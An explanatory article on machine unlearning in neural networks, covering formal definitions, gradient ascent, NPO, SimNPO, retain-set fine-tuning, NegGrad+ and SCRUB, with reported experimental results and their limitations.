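# Unlearning by fine-tuning in neural networks: how the heuristics work and how reliable they are

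## What it means for a network to unlearn data

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model that has already been trained. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen those data, produced with a small fraction of the computation needed to train a new one. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang named the field in 2015, though work on removing single examples from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, goes back to about 2000. Most of the interest today is in neural networks.

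Much of the early push for unlearning came from law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data, and California's privacy act includes a similar right. Machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as also covering models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still open to debate.

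Erasing a record from a database may keep the data out of future models, but it does not change models that have already learned from it (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020, *Descent-to-Delete*).

### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photo, through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces a score for each possible answer. An image classifier scores labels such as "cat" and "dog", while a language model scores every word fragment that might come next. Large language models have billions of weights, and none of them belongs to any one training example. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn against picturing a model as a database from which someone can delete a row.

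The loss measures how wrong the network is on one example. For most classifiers and language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero, 90% gives about 0.1, and 1% gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set low.

The search goes by gradient descent. For each weight, calculus supplies a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then works out the slopes again and takes another step. Going through the whole dataset for each step would take too long, so a step uses a small random handful of examples, a minibatch:

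new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the minibatch)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The examples in a minibatch affect the weights only through their average.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, but it starts from the weights of a trained network instead of random ones. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, or to adapt an image classifier to medical scans. It takes little compute because the network already does most of what they want. The common unlearning methods for large networks are also fine-tuning, but part of the training usually pushes the network to do worse on examples it has already learned.

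### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 50,000 photos and one user withdraws 100 of them. Those 100 are the forget set, and the other 49,900 are the retain set. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual standard of comparison because the 100 photos never influenced its weights. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024), like many other papers, calls it the oracle.

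The retrained model may still classify the forgotten photos correctly. If they were ordinary pictures of cats, it will recognise most of them because it learned about cats from other people's pictures. An unlearned model that gets all 100 wrong therefore fails to meet the standard, as does one that does too well on them.

To state this exactly, write A for the training procedure, S for the full training set, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Training involves chance, so A(S) is a draw from a range of possible models, some likelier than others. An unlearning procedure U takes a trained model and the forget set and returns a new model. Under a definition that goes back to Ginart and colleagues in 2019, U is exact if

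U(A(S), F) has the same distribution as A(R).

Over many runs, unlearning must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining does. Discarding the old model and retraining trivially meets this definition.

For deep networks exact unlearning usually costs too much computation or too much accuracy, so theorists also use a weaker demand. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set O of possible models,

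Pr[U(A(S), F) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(R) is in O] + δ

Pr[A(R) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(S), F) is in O] + δ

Under this formula, for any property a model might have, the chance that an unlearned model has it must be at most e^ε times the chance that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with the two swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 20% of retrained models misread a certain photo, then between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must misread it. Seeing a model misread the photo therefore reveals very little about whether it was unlearned or retrained. The formula comes from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation.

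### Why the definition speaks of many models

Successful unlearning can't simply be defined as producing the same weights as retraining, or nearly the same, because retraining has no single result. Training starts from random weights and draws its minibatches in random order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes how, even with both of these fixed, repeated runs end in slightly different weights, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

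A model can also be nearly equal to the retrained model and still reveal that it was trained on the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each weight responds to only one training example and stays at exactly zero if that example is absent. If a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there.

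Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that even weights identical to those from training without an example do not prove that a model has unlearned it. A training log can list the weights after every step and the minibatch used for that step. Since each step depends only on the minibatch's average gradient, a minibatch without the example may produce practically the same step as one that contains it. Replacing every minibatch that contains the example with such a substitute makes the log describe a plausible training run that never used the example but ended in the same weights. Under a definition based only on weights, the unchanged model has therefore unlearned the example.

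Thudi and colleagues proved that, under random sampling of the data and for any fixed tolerance, the probability that suitable substitutes exist approaches 1 as minibatches grow. In an experiment with minibatches of 1,000, they reproduced single training steps of a small handwritten-digit network to within about 10⁻⁶.

That match is apparently not close enough to fool an auditor who can inspect the log. Suliman and colleagues measured the ordinary rounding differences between repeated runs and found that the errors left by substituted data were often several orders of magnitude larger, and so easy to detect. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that data able to mimic a given example's gradient are very rare. Both results weaken the threat of an owner faking unlearning. The point about definitions still holds, because it requires only duplicate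 data. If two users upload the same photo, a run that draws one copy and a run that draws the other give identical weights, so inspecting the weights can't show whose photo was used.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and cannot be established by inspecting the resulting model. The (ε, δ) definition partly fits this view, because it concerns what U does over all its runs and for every forget set. An outsider still cannot use it to check whether a particular model's owner really ran U, so Thudi and colleagues want algorithms that an auditor can verify. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise describes definitions anchored to retraining as generally not auditable. Testing is easier for researchers who run a method themselves, because they can produce many models by unlearning and by retraining and compare the outputs.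 One way to compare them is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data.

### Why not simply retrain?

Retraining from scratch gives the right answer by definition, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models. It discards everything the earlier training achieved, even though only a handful of examples may need to be removed. Bogen and colleagues add that thousands of people might ask for deletion from the same model. Handling requests in batches would reduce the number of retraining runs, but many could still be needed.

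For simple models, some unlearning methods come with a proven guarantee. Logistic regression and similar methods have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl when plotted against the weights. With a standard penalty on large weights, the bowl has exactly one lowest point, and training finds it from any starting weights. Removing one example out of many thousands changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point by an amount that can be bounded in advance. Unlearning starts from the old weights, takes one or a few steps towards the new lowest point, and relies on random noise large enough to hide the remaining gap. Neel and colleagues take ordinary gradient steps and then add noise to the weights. Guo and colleagues take one larger step that also uses the bowl's curvature, and they add the randomness to the loss at training time. Both prove that the result satisfies an (ε, δ) guarantee.

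Removing data this way is much faster than retraining. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 15.6 seconds and removed data from it in 0.04 seconds. But the guarantee lowers accuracy, and errors add up with each removal until the owner has to retrain. In a scene-recognition task where only the last, linear layer had learned from the data to be removed, accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining.

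None of this carries over to a deep network trained in the normal way. Its loss has many low regions instead of one, and where training ends up depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Leaving out a few examples from the start can lead training to a different region. Without a useful bound on the distance to the retrained models, nobody knows how much noise would hide the difference, and enough noise to be safe may ruin the network. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported by their method. Guarantees for large networks do exist, but according to Georgiev and colleagues, the methods that offer them tend to reduce accuracy considerably or require significant changes to how the network trains. One such scheme splits the data among several separate networks so that a deletion means retraining only one of them, but it can't be applied to a model already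 trained as a single network.

Such owners were left with heuristics, which are fine-tuning recipes that have a plausible rationale but no proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Researchers judge them by experiment. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) still call unlearning methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments", though they grant that the methods show erasure from a model is possible in principle.

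### Three aims with one name

People ask for unlearning for different reasons, and the retrained model suits one of them much better than the others.

Retraining without the forget set is a suitable standard for deleting a person's data. The request identifies which examples to forget, there is usually nothing wrong with them as data, and the retrained model is exactly what the person could ask for. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as at its core a computational problem, because the desired result is known but retraining takes too much computation.

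Undoing the effect of bad data is harder to define, because developers seldom find all of it. Goel and colleagues altered 1% of a classifier's training images, giving each a small patch of white pixels and a false label, so that the network learned to give the false answer whenever the patch appeared. They then assumed that developers had identified only some of the altered images, and retrained the network without those. The fault survived even when as much as 80% had been identified. The retrained model had unlearned its forget set perfectly, but it learned the fault from the altered images that remained in the retain set.

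In the same experiments, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens weights that matter unusually much to the forget set, removed the fault with only 10% of the altered images identified. It succeeded as a repair because its result did not resemble the retrained model, so it failed by the standard for deletion. It also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and it failed completely on a second kind of bad data, in which half the images in two classes carried the other class's label. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that gives unlearning methods every poisoned example, found that their success still varied considerably with the type and setting of the poisoning.

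The third aim is to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make a toxin or what a copyrighted character looks like. The developer starts without a list of examples to forget. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as their case. An image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of him may still draw something very like him by generalising from the remaining data. The forget set could be widened to include photos of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, or even comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, but a wide set would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose. Deleting a phone number from the training data may also fail, because a model that has learned how phone numbers look may still produce that one.

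Successfully unlearning a piece of knowledge does not amount to deleting the data either. A developer might stop a model from ever printing a person's phone number by suppression, which blocks the output while the weights still hold the information. The person's data would still influence the model, and Bogen and colleagues think a law that explicitly required the removal of training data would probably not accept this.

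## Gradient ascent: raising the loss on the data to be forgotten

The simplest of these recipes, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with the sign of the gradient reversed:

new weights = old weights + η × (average gradient over the forget set)

Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the examples to be forgotten fastest. Gradient ascent doesn't need the retain set and usually takes few steps, so it uses very little compute compared with retraining.

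Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the usual rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The original training lowered the loss on the forget set and the retain set together, so raising it on the forget set should roughly undo that set's share of the training and leave something close to the retrained model. This approximation may be poor, because each step of the original training started from different weights and affected the steps after it. Ascent starts from the final weights and need not retrace that path.

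### From image classifiers to language models

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried gradient ascent on image classifiers as one of several simple baselines for their own methods, which add noise to the weights. They called it "negative gradient", which later papers shortened to NegGrad. They trained the classifiers on either CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, or the faces of ten celebrities. The forget set was either a whole class or 100 images from one class.

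When forgetting a whole class, NegGrad closely matched the retrained model, which had never seen the class. Both misclassified every image of it, and on the faces both had a test error of 18.4%. NegGrad failed completely at forgetting 100 images. Retrained networks misclassified 15.3% of the forgotten faces and 19.3% of the forgotten photos, while the NegGrad networks still got every one right, as they had before unlearning. When Golatkar and colleagues trained the unlearned networks on the forgotten images again, the networks recovered so quickly that the researchers concluded very little information had left the weights.

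Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to text in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, and chose passages of 200 tokens (word fragments) that the models had largely memorised. The loss of a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the text before it, and gradient ascent raises that sum.

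They stopped the ascent once the model did no better on the forgotten passages than it did, on average, on text it had never seen. This had to hold both for how often the model's top guess was the actual next token and for how much of a passage it wrote out correctly when given the beginning. With 32 passages to forget, the largest model fell from 93.4% to 31.0% on the first measure, below the 34.0% for unseen text. Its average accuracy on nine standard test sets fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model's average on those test sets fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score for writing dialogue fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

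This is still the best practical result for plain ascent on language models in this early work, largely because the stopping rule gave ascent an approximate place to stop. The rule was crude because it used a single average for all passages, however predictable or odd each one was. The second measure also ended at 1.6% in the largest model, compared with 5.5% for unseen text, so by that measure the model had become worse at continuing the passages than if it had never read them.

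The results varied with the amount and kind of text. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting the same 128 in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. Forgetting eight passages of Enron emails lowered the middle-sized model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight from patent documents lowered it by 4.5. Some runs improved the model on particular tests. The result for batches may not hold in general. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods of this kind degrade a model significantly when applied repeatedly.

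### Why the steps grow

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class of one training photo a probability of 0.99, which is a loss of 0.01. The retrained model would give it 0.90, a loss of 0.105. The target loss for this photo is therefore 0.105, but whoever runs the unlearning doesn't know that.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If p is the probability of the right class, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. At the start the slope is only 0.01, so ascent barely changes the logit. The slope rises as the probability falls. The last column below assumes that ascent changes this one logit directly, with a learning rate of 1.

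| Probability of the right class | Loss | Gradient on the logit | Steps since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (start) | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.90 (retrained model) | 0.105 | 0.10 | about 90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 6 |

Ascent takes about 90 steps to bring the probability of the correct class down to the target of 0.90. Eleven steps later that probability is 0.5, and after six more it is close to zero. Pushing the loss past the target is called overshooting. It happens because the update rule stays the same at the target, where the steps are already getting larger.

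Ordinary training uses the same slope but, unlike ascent, slows down as it succeeds, because it moves towards p = 1, where the slope vanishes. Its loss also cannot fall below zero. The loss under ascent has no upper limit, because each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to it and the probability can keep halving indefinitely.

The slow start may also explain why NegGrad left all 100 images correctly classified. Those networks had fitted their training images perfectly, so the gradients were probably tiny, and a run that ends too early changes no predictions. A few more steps with the same settings could have produced the opposite failure.

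### Collapse in language models

A language model is a classifier over its vocabulary, so the same arithmetic applies to each token. Zhang and colleagues point out that once the probability of the right token is near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit stays near its full size. An example that the model has already "forgotten" therefore keeps changing the weights as strongly as ever. Each step can shift the model's output by a constant amount, and the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps.

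The same weights also hold the model's grammar and everything else it has learned, and most of the text in a forget set isn't secret. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, note that a sentence giving someone's birthplace consists mainly of words the model also needs in other contexts. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of those words along with the city's name.

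Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark built from invented biographies of 200 authors. They started with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned all the biographies and used ascent to remove some. The model's general ability quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Its answers about the forgotten authors briefly became more like those of a retrained model, then less like them. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the match was best at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied between cases, and they found no pattern.

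Jang and colleagues avoided the worst of this damage by using unseen text to decide when to stop and by forgetting only a few passages at a time, but their results still showed signs of it. Their middle-sized model's average accuracy on the nine test sets barely changed (49.8% before, 49.7% after), while its dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. A model may still choose correctly among given answers after the text it generates has begun to get worse.

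### NPO: a smaller step for text that is already unlikely

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. It adapts direct preference optimization, which trains assistants on pairs of responses, making the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, both relative to the original model. NPO treats each text to be forgotten as a worse response and leaves out the better one.

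Let r be the probability of the forgotten text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. It starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. For one text,

NPO loss = (2/b) × log(1 + r^b)

where b is a positive constant that the user sets. Training lowers this loss by ordinary gradient descent.

To get the step, take the slope. The slope of log(1 + r^b) is the slope of r^b divided by 1 + r^b, and the slope of r^b is b × r^b times the slope of log r. The b cancels with the one in 2/b. Since the original model never changes, the slope of log r is simply the slope of the current log-probability of the text, which is exactly what plain ascent works with. So

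NPO step = ascent step × 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

The direction for each text is that of ascent, and only the weight on it differs. With b = 0.1:

- At r = 1, the weight is 1, and NPO is the same as ascent.
- At r = 0.1, r^b is 0.79 and the weight is 0.89.
- At r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^b is 0.1 and the weight is 0.18.

The last case is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 20 tokens reaches r = 10⁻¹⁰ when each token is about a third as likely as before. The weight therefore slows the ascent on a sentence at changes that unlearning can plausibly produce, but it has a much weaker effect on a single prediction. As b approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

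In the photo example, the target of 0.90 corresponds to r = 0.91, where the weight is 0.995, so NPO reaches the target almost as fast as ascent does. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, the weight is still 0.77, and the step is nearly eight times as large as it was at the target. The weight depends on how far the probability has fallen from the original model's value, and its formula does not include the retrained model's value.

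People often describe NPO's advantage as a bounded loss. The NPO loss can't go below zero, while the quantity that ascent minimises, the negative of the ordinary loss, can fall without limit. But the NPO loss approaches zero only as r does, so minimising it fully would drive the probability of the forgotten text to zero, just as ascent would.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues makes both points precise for logistic regression, provided the forgotten examples are nearly orthogonal (their inputs have almost nothing in common) and there are no more of them than the input has dimensions. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore multiplies the distance by about a thousand under ascent and about doubles it under NPO. However, the theorem's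 lower bound on NPO's movement also keeps growing, so the weights never settle.

NPO did better than gradient ascent on TOFU. The model's resemblance to the retrained model levelled off after several passes through the data, instead of peaking and then crashing, and its text stayed more readable. But NPO can still damage a model's general ability. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, it lowered a model's general score on TOFU from 0.76 to 0.11.

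Zhou and colleagues suspected that raising the loss on ordinary words was causing the damage, so they had ChatGPT-4 mark the sensitive words and applied NPO only to those. The score still fell by 74%, and the loss rose on the unmarked words too. They explain that a token's probability depends on its logit relative to those of all other tokens. The model can make a city's name less likely by lowering its logit, or by raising the logits of many unrelated tokens, which distorts its other predictions. Adding ordinary training on the harmless words slowed the damage considerably.

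### What SimNPO changes

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected to NPO's use of the original model as a reference. Every text starts at r = 1, so NPO behaves much like plain ascent early in the run, and during that period they saw general ability drop more than with their own method. For the same reason, NPO at first treats a passage the model has memorized the same as one it has barely learned, although the second may need hardly any unlearning. In their tests, NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half of the forgotten answers than on the shorter half.

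Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula. It replaces r by q, the geometric mean of the current probabilities of the text's tokens. In its standard form,

SimNPO loss = (2/b) × log(1 + q^b)

and the same derivation as before gives

SimNPO step = ascent step × 2q^b / (1 + q^b) × 1/(number of tokens)

The first factor now depends on the text's current likelihood, so a barely remembered passage gets a smaller push from the first step onward. Dividing by length keeps long texts from dominating just because they have more tokens. Fan and colleagues report slightly better results than NPO's on TOFU.

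Without the reference, no term in SimNPO's forgetting loss holds the model close to the original, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that the model often drifts far away as a result. Its general ability also fell starkly, even with a loss on retained data added. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) still evaluates SimNPO, and describes it as working without any training on retained data. Fan and colleagues do include such training in their version, so results under the name SimNPO aren't always comparable.

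SimNPO's target is no better than NPO's. Its loss is also lowest at q = 0, where the text is impossible. A retrained model would normally give a forgotten biography some modest probability, since it can still write English and follow the usual form of a biography.

### A proof that one step can succeed

Despite these problems, ascent can work in some models. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size can unlearn an example from a linear predictor or from a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

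The proof rests on a known fact about long training. When a model of this kind learns to separate two classes and training continues long after every example is correct, the weights turn towards a solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the correct class. For the ReLU network, the weights may approach a point that meets only the first-order conditions for a solution, known as the KKT conditions, without being the best one. At any such point the weights are a sum with one term for each training example:

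weights = λ₁ × (direction of example 1) + λ₂ × (direction of example 2) + …

Each example's direction is the one that raises its margin fastest, and its λ, which is never negative, measures how much the example contributed. An ascent step on example 1 moves the weights backwards along its direction. If the step is λ₁ times as long as the direction vector, it removes example 1's term exactly and leaves the others unchanged.

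To get a step of that length, Melamed and colleagues set the learning rate to λ₁ divided by the size of the loss's slope at that example. This cancels the effect that made the steps grow in the photo example, so the step size depends on what the example contributed to the weights, regardless of how confident the model is about it.

The remaining terms have the right form for a model trained on the retain set, but they are a solution only if the other examples still have the right margins. In a linear predictor, deleting the term changes another example's margin by λ₁ times the inner product of the two inputs, which measures how much they point the same way. The proof therefore assumes that all inputs are nearly orthogonal. The proof for the ReLU network requires an extra argument, because even a small change in the weights might switch some units on or off. Melamed and colleagues construct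 a slightly corrected network in which every unit keeps its state on the remaining examples, and show that ascent produces a network very close to it.

Under their success criterion, an unlearned model passes if its weights point in nearly the same direction as some set of weights that nearly meets the KKT conditions for the retain set. The tolerance τ limits the difference in direction, and ε and δ limit the violation of the conditions. A linear predictor has only one best solution, so a model that passes is close to the retrained model. For a ReLU network, many sets of weights may meet the conditions, and a model that passes may be close to a different one from the retrained model. The authors therefore call the criterion a necessary condition for success.

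The test can also be easy to pass. In an ideal case with m orthogonal examples of equal weight, a model that has unlearned nothing still has a cosine similarity of √((m−1)/m) with the correct answer, where 1 means the same direction. This is 0.95 with 10 examples and 0.99999 with 50,000. Melamed and colleagues show that leaving the network unchanged scores measurably worse than their step, but the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m and is clear only if the other errors are smaller than the gap.

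The assumptions are far from practice. The network has one hidden layer and two classes, and only the hidden layer learns. The largest inner product allowed between two inputs of length about 1 is 0.01/(4mn), where m is the number of examples and n the number of hidden units. With the 10 examples and 400 units used in the paper's experiment, that limit is about 0.0000006. The experiment's inputs were random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, whose inner products are typically around 0.03. Random inputs would need more than a trillion dimensions to meet the condition. Real photos or sentences resemble one another far more than random vectors do.

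The experiment is encouraging because the calculated step worked outside the range that the theorem covers. Much shorter or longer steps left larger violations of the conditions. But the networks had trained for 100,000 passes over their ten examples, which brought them close to the kind of solution that the proof needs. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only a few times, so the sum of contributions and the λ that sets the step may not be available.

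The result extends to forgetting several examples in one step if each has its own coefficient, but the errors grow with the number of examples. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, for data drawn from two well-separated random clusters, the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability. They leave deeper networks and the link to membership inference as open problems.

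The theorem therefore supports only a single step, with its size calculated separately for each example. In practice, people usually take many steps with one learning rate and have no λ to guide their choice of it. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh et al., 2024) compared 18 methods on deep image classifiers and found that plain ascent "consistently performs poorly" even after an extensive search for good settings. It recommended replacing plain ascent as a baseline with a version that also trains on the retain set.

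## Training on the retained data, alone and combined with ascent

Another method ignores the forget set and continues ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes the average loss over the retained examples, and its main settings are the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Practitioners hope that whatever the network learned only from the forget set will fade. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, trace this hope to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network trained on a new task to lose its skill at an old one.

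But unlike a new task, the retain set is data the network has usually fitted almost perfectly, so the gradients are close to zero and the weights barely move. The loss on the examples to be forgotten also starts near zero, and no term in the fine-tuning loss pushes it up. It rises only as a side effect of updates on the retained examples.

Fine-tuning on the retained data alone can leave a model's weights unchanged. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. The retained example has inputs (1, 0) and correct output 2. The example to be forgotten has inputs (0, 1) and correct output 3. Training on both from zero gives the weights (2, 3). When fine-tuning on the retained example begins, the model already outputs 2 for it, so the error and the gradient are zero and the weights stay at (2, 3). Retraining from zero on the retained example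 alone would have given the weights (2, 0) and an output of 0 for the example to be forgotten.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* that fine-tuning on the retained data leaves a linear regression model unchanged when it has more weights than training examples and the target values contain no noise. Fine-tuning moves the weights only as far as needed to fit the retained data, and the original weights already fit it. This holds even when the retained data and the data to be forgotten share features.

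Deep networks can come close to this. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier to forget a whole class, it misclassified only 8% of that class's images, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning took about 3% as long as retraining. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helps very little. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 3,000 plain gradient steps shrink an unused weight by 1.5%.

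Fine-tuning sometimes works. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), it reduced accuracy on a forgotten class of handwritten digits to zero. Forgetting a whole class is probably an easier case, because every step on a retained image slightly lowers the missing class's score. Cadet and colleagues also call fine-tuning a reliable baseline when the settings are right. But they tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them partly by comparing accuracy with the retrained model's, which a developer trying to avoid retraining can't do.

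### NegGrad+

Training on the retain set alone does little to make the network forget, while the forget set alone may not contain enough information to unlearn correctly. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models once the same examples are removed. For instance, a program that reports the largest number in its data returns 9 for both {3, 9} and {8, 9}. After the 9 is deleted, it should return 3 for the first set and 8 for the second, but the old output doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

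Descent-ascent methods use both sets. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed NegGrad+ as a stronger version of plain ascent:

NegGrad+ loss = β × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set)

Training lowers this loss by ordinary gradient descent for a fixed number of passes. The developer chooses the number of passes, the learning rate, and β, which is between 0 and 1. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that training quickly diverges if β is small. They used 0.95 to forget 25 images out of 500, and 0.9999 on the full datasets.

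Each term is an average, so the weight of a single example depends on the size of its set as well as on β. With 25 forgotten and 475 retained images, a β of 0.95 gives every image the same weight, with the sign reversed for the forgotten ones. With 100 forgotten images out of 40,000, a β of 0.9999 gives each forgotten image about one twenty-fifth of the weight of a retained one. A β that works for one forget set may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

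The weight on the ascent has to be small because the forget gradients grow during ascent, while the retain gradients start near zero and grow only once damage has begun. The two gradients can also cancel. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) derives, for a simplified setting, the minimum weight on the retain set that prevents the model from forgetting the data it should keep. A sufficient weight protects the retain set, but the forget loss can still rise indefinitely, because a network large enough to fit the retain set perfectly can keep lowering the NegGrad+ loss by making the forgotten examples less likely.

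### SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues' main proposal was SCRUB, which compares two copies of the network. The original model, with its weights frozen, is the teacher. The student starts as an exact copy, and training changes only the student. For an example x, let d(x) be the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The overall loss is

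SCRUB loss = α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average ordinary loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

The student thus stays close to the teacher on retained examples and moves away from it on forgotten ones. Minimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates:

1. Copy the original model to make the student.
2. Go through the forget set once in minibatches, changing the student's weights to raise d.
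3. Go through the retain set once, changing the weights to lower α × d + γ × the ordinary loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
5. If the retained examples have suffered, repeat step 3 alone.
6. Stop when the error on the forget set has risen and the error on the retain set is still low.

At the start, the student and teacher agree, so d and its slope are both zero. Some other small change, such as weight decay, has to separate them before the push has any effect. After that, if the teacher was nearly certain of a photo's class, d behaves almost exactly like the ordinary loss, so step 2 is close to gradient ascent, with the same growing steps and no upper limit.

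The developer must choose α, γ, the number of passes over each set, the learning rate and when to reduce it. The two batch sizes also matter because they determine the number of steps in each pass. To forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, Kurmanji and colleagues used batches of 16 for the forget set and 64 for the retain set, which gives about 7 steps away from the teacher for every 600 or so towards it. With too few passes over the forget set, the forget error fell back. They tried 25 combinations of α and γ between 0.1 and 3 and found that SCRUB was not very sensitive to either.

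Other researchers sometimes use this name for a different algorithm. Goel and colleagues used gradient ascent on the ordinary loss for the forget steps, limited these to the first 200 of 1,000 steps, and reported the best of eight values of α for each result.

SCRUB aims for a high error on the forget set, which is too high for deleting someone's data. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added an optional procedure called rewinding:

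1. Save the student after every pass.
2. When SCRUB finishes, measure the final student's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, use only cats.
3. Return the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that number.

If the final student misreads 20% of the held-out cats, rewinding picks the saved student that misreads about 20% of the forgotten ones. The reasoning is that a model that never saw the forgotten cats should do about as well on them as on other unseen cats. Like Jang and colleagues' rule for plain ascent, this gives an approximate stopping point but relies on one average, so some cats may be forgotten too much and others too little. The 20% target may be too high if the ascent has also damaged the model's recognition of cats in general. Rewinding also can't help when SCRUB ends with too little forgetting,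 a failure the researchers report.

### The case for SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues claimed that SCRUB was by far the most consistent method for forgetting data without harming the model. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, with two kinds of image network, for three uses of unlearning.

For removing biases, success meant the highest possible error on the forget set, and SCRUB did very well by this measure. When SCRUB was applied to one network to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 70% of them, while its overall test error rose only from 17.4% to 18.0%. The retrained model misclassified 30%, so SCRUB greatly overshot the standard for deletion, which is to match the retrained model.

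The test with wrong labels gives stronger support. The researchers swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes, trained a network, and then used each method to forget all 100. The original network confused the two classes on 92 of 200 test images. Fine-tuning on the retain set lowered this to 79 and NegGrad+ to 69. SCRUB reached 20, close to the retrained model's 18. Here, matching the retrained model and repairing the errors both mean reducing the confusion, so forgetting aggressively does no obvious harm.

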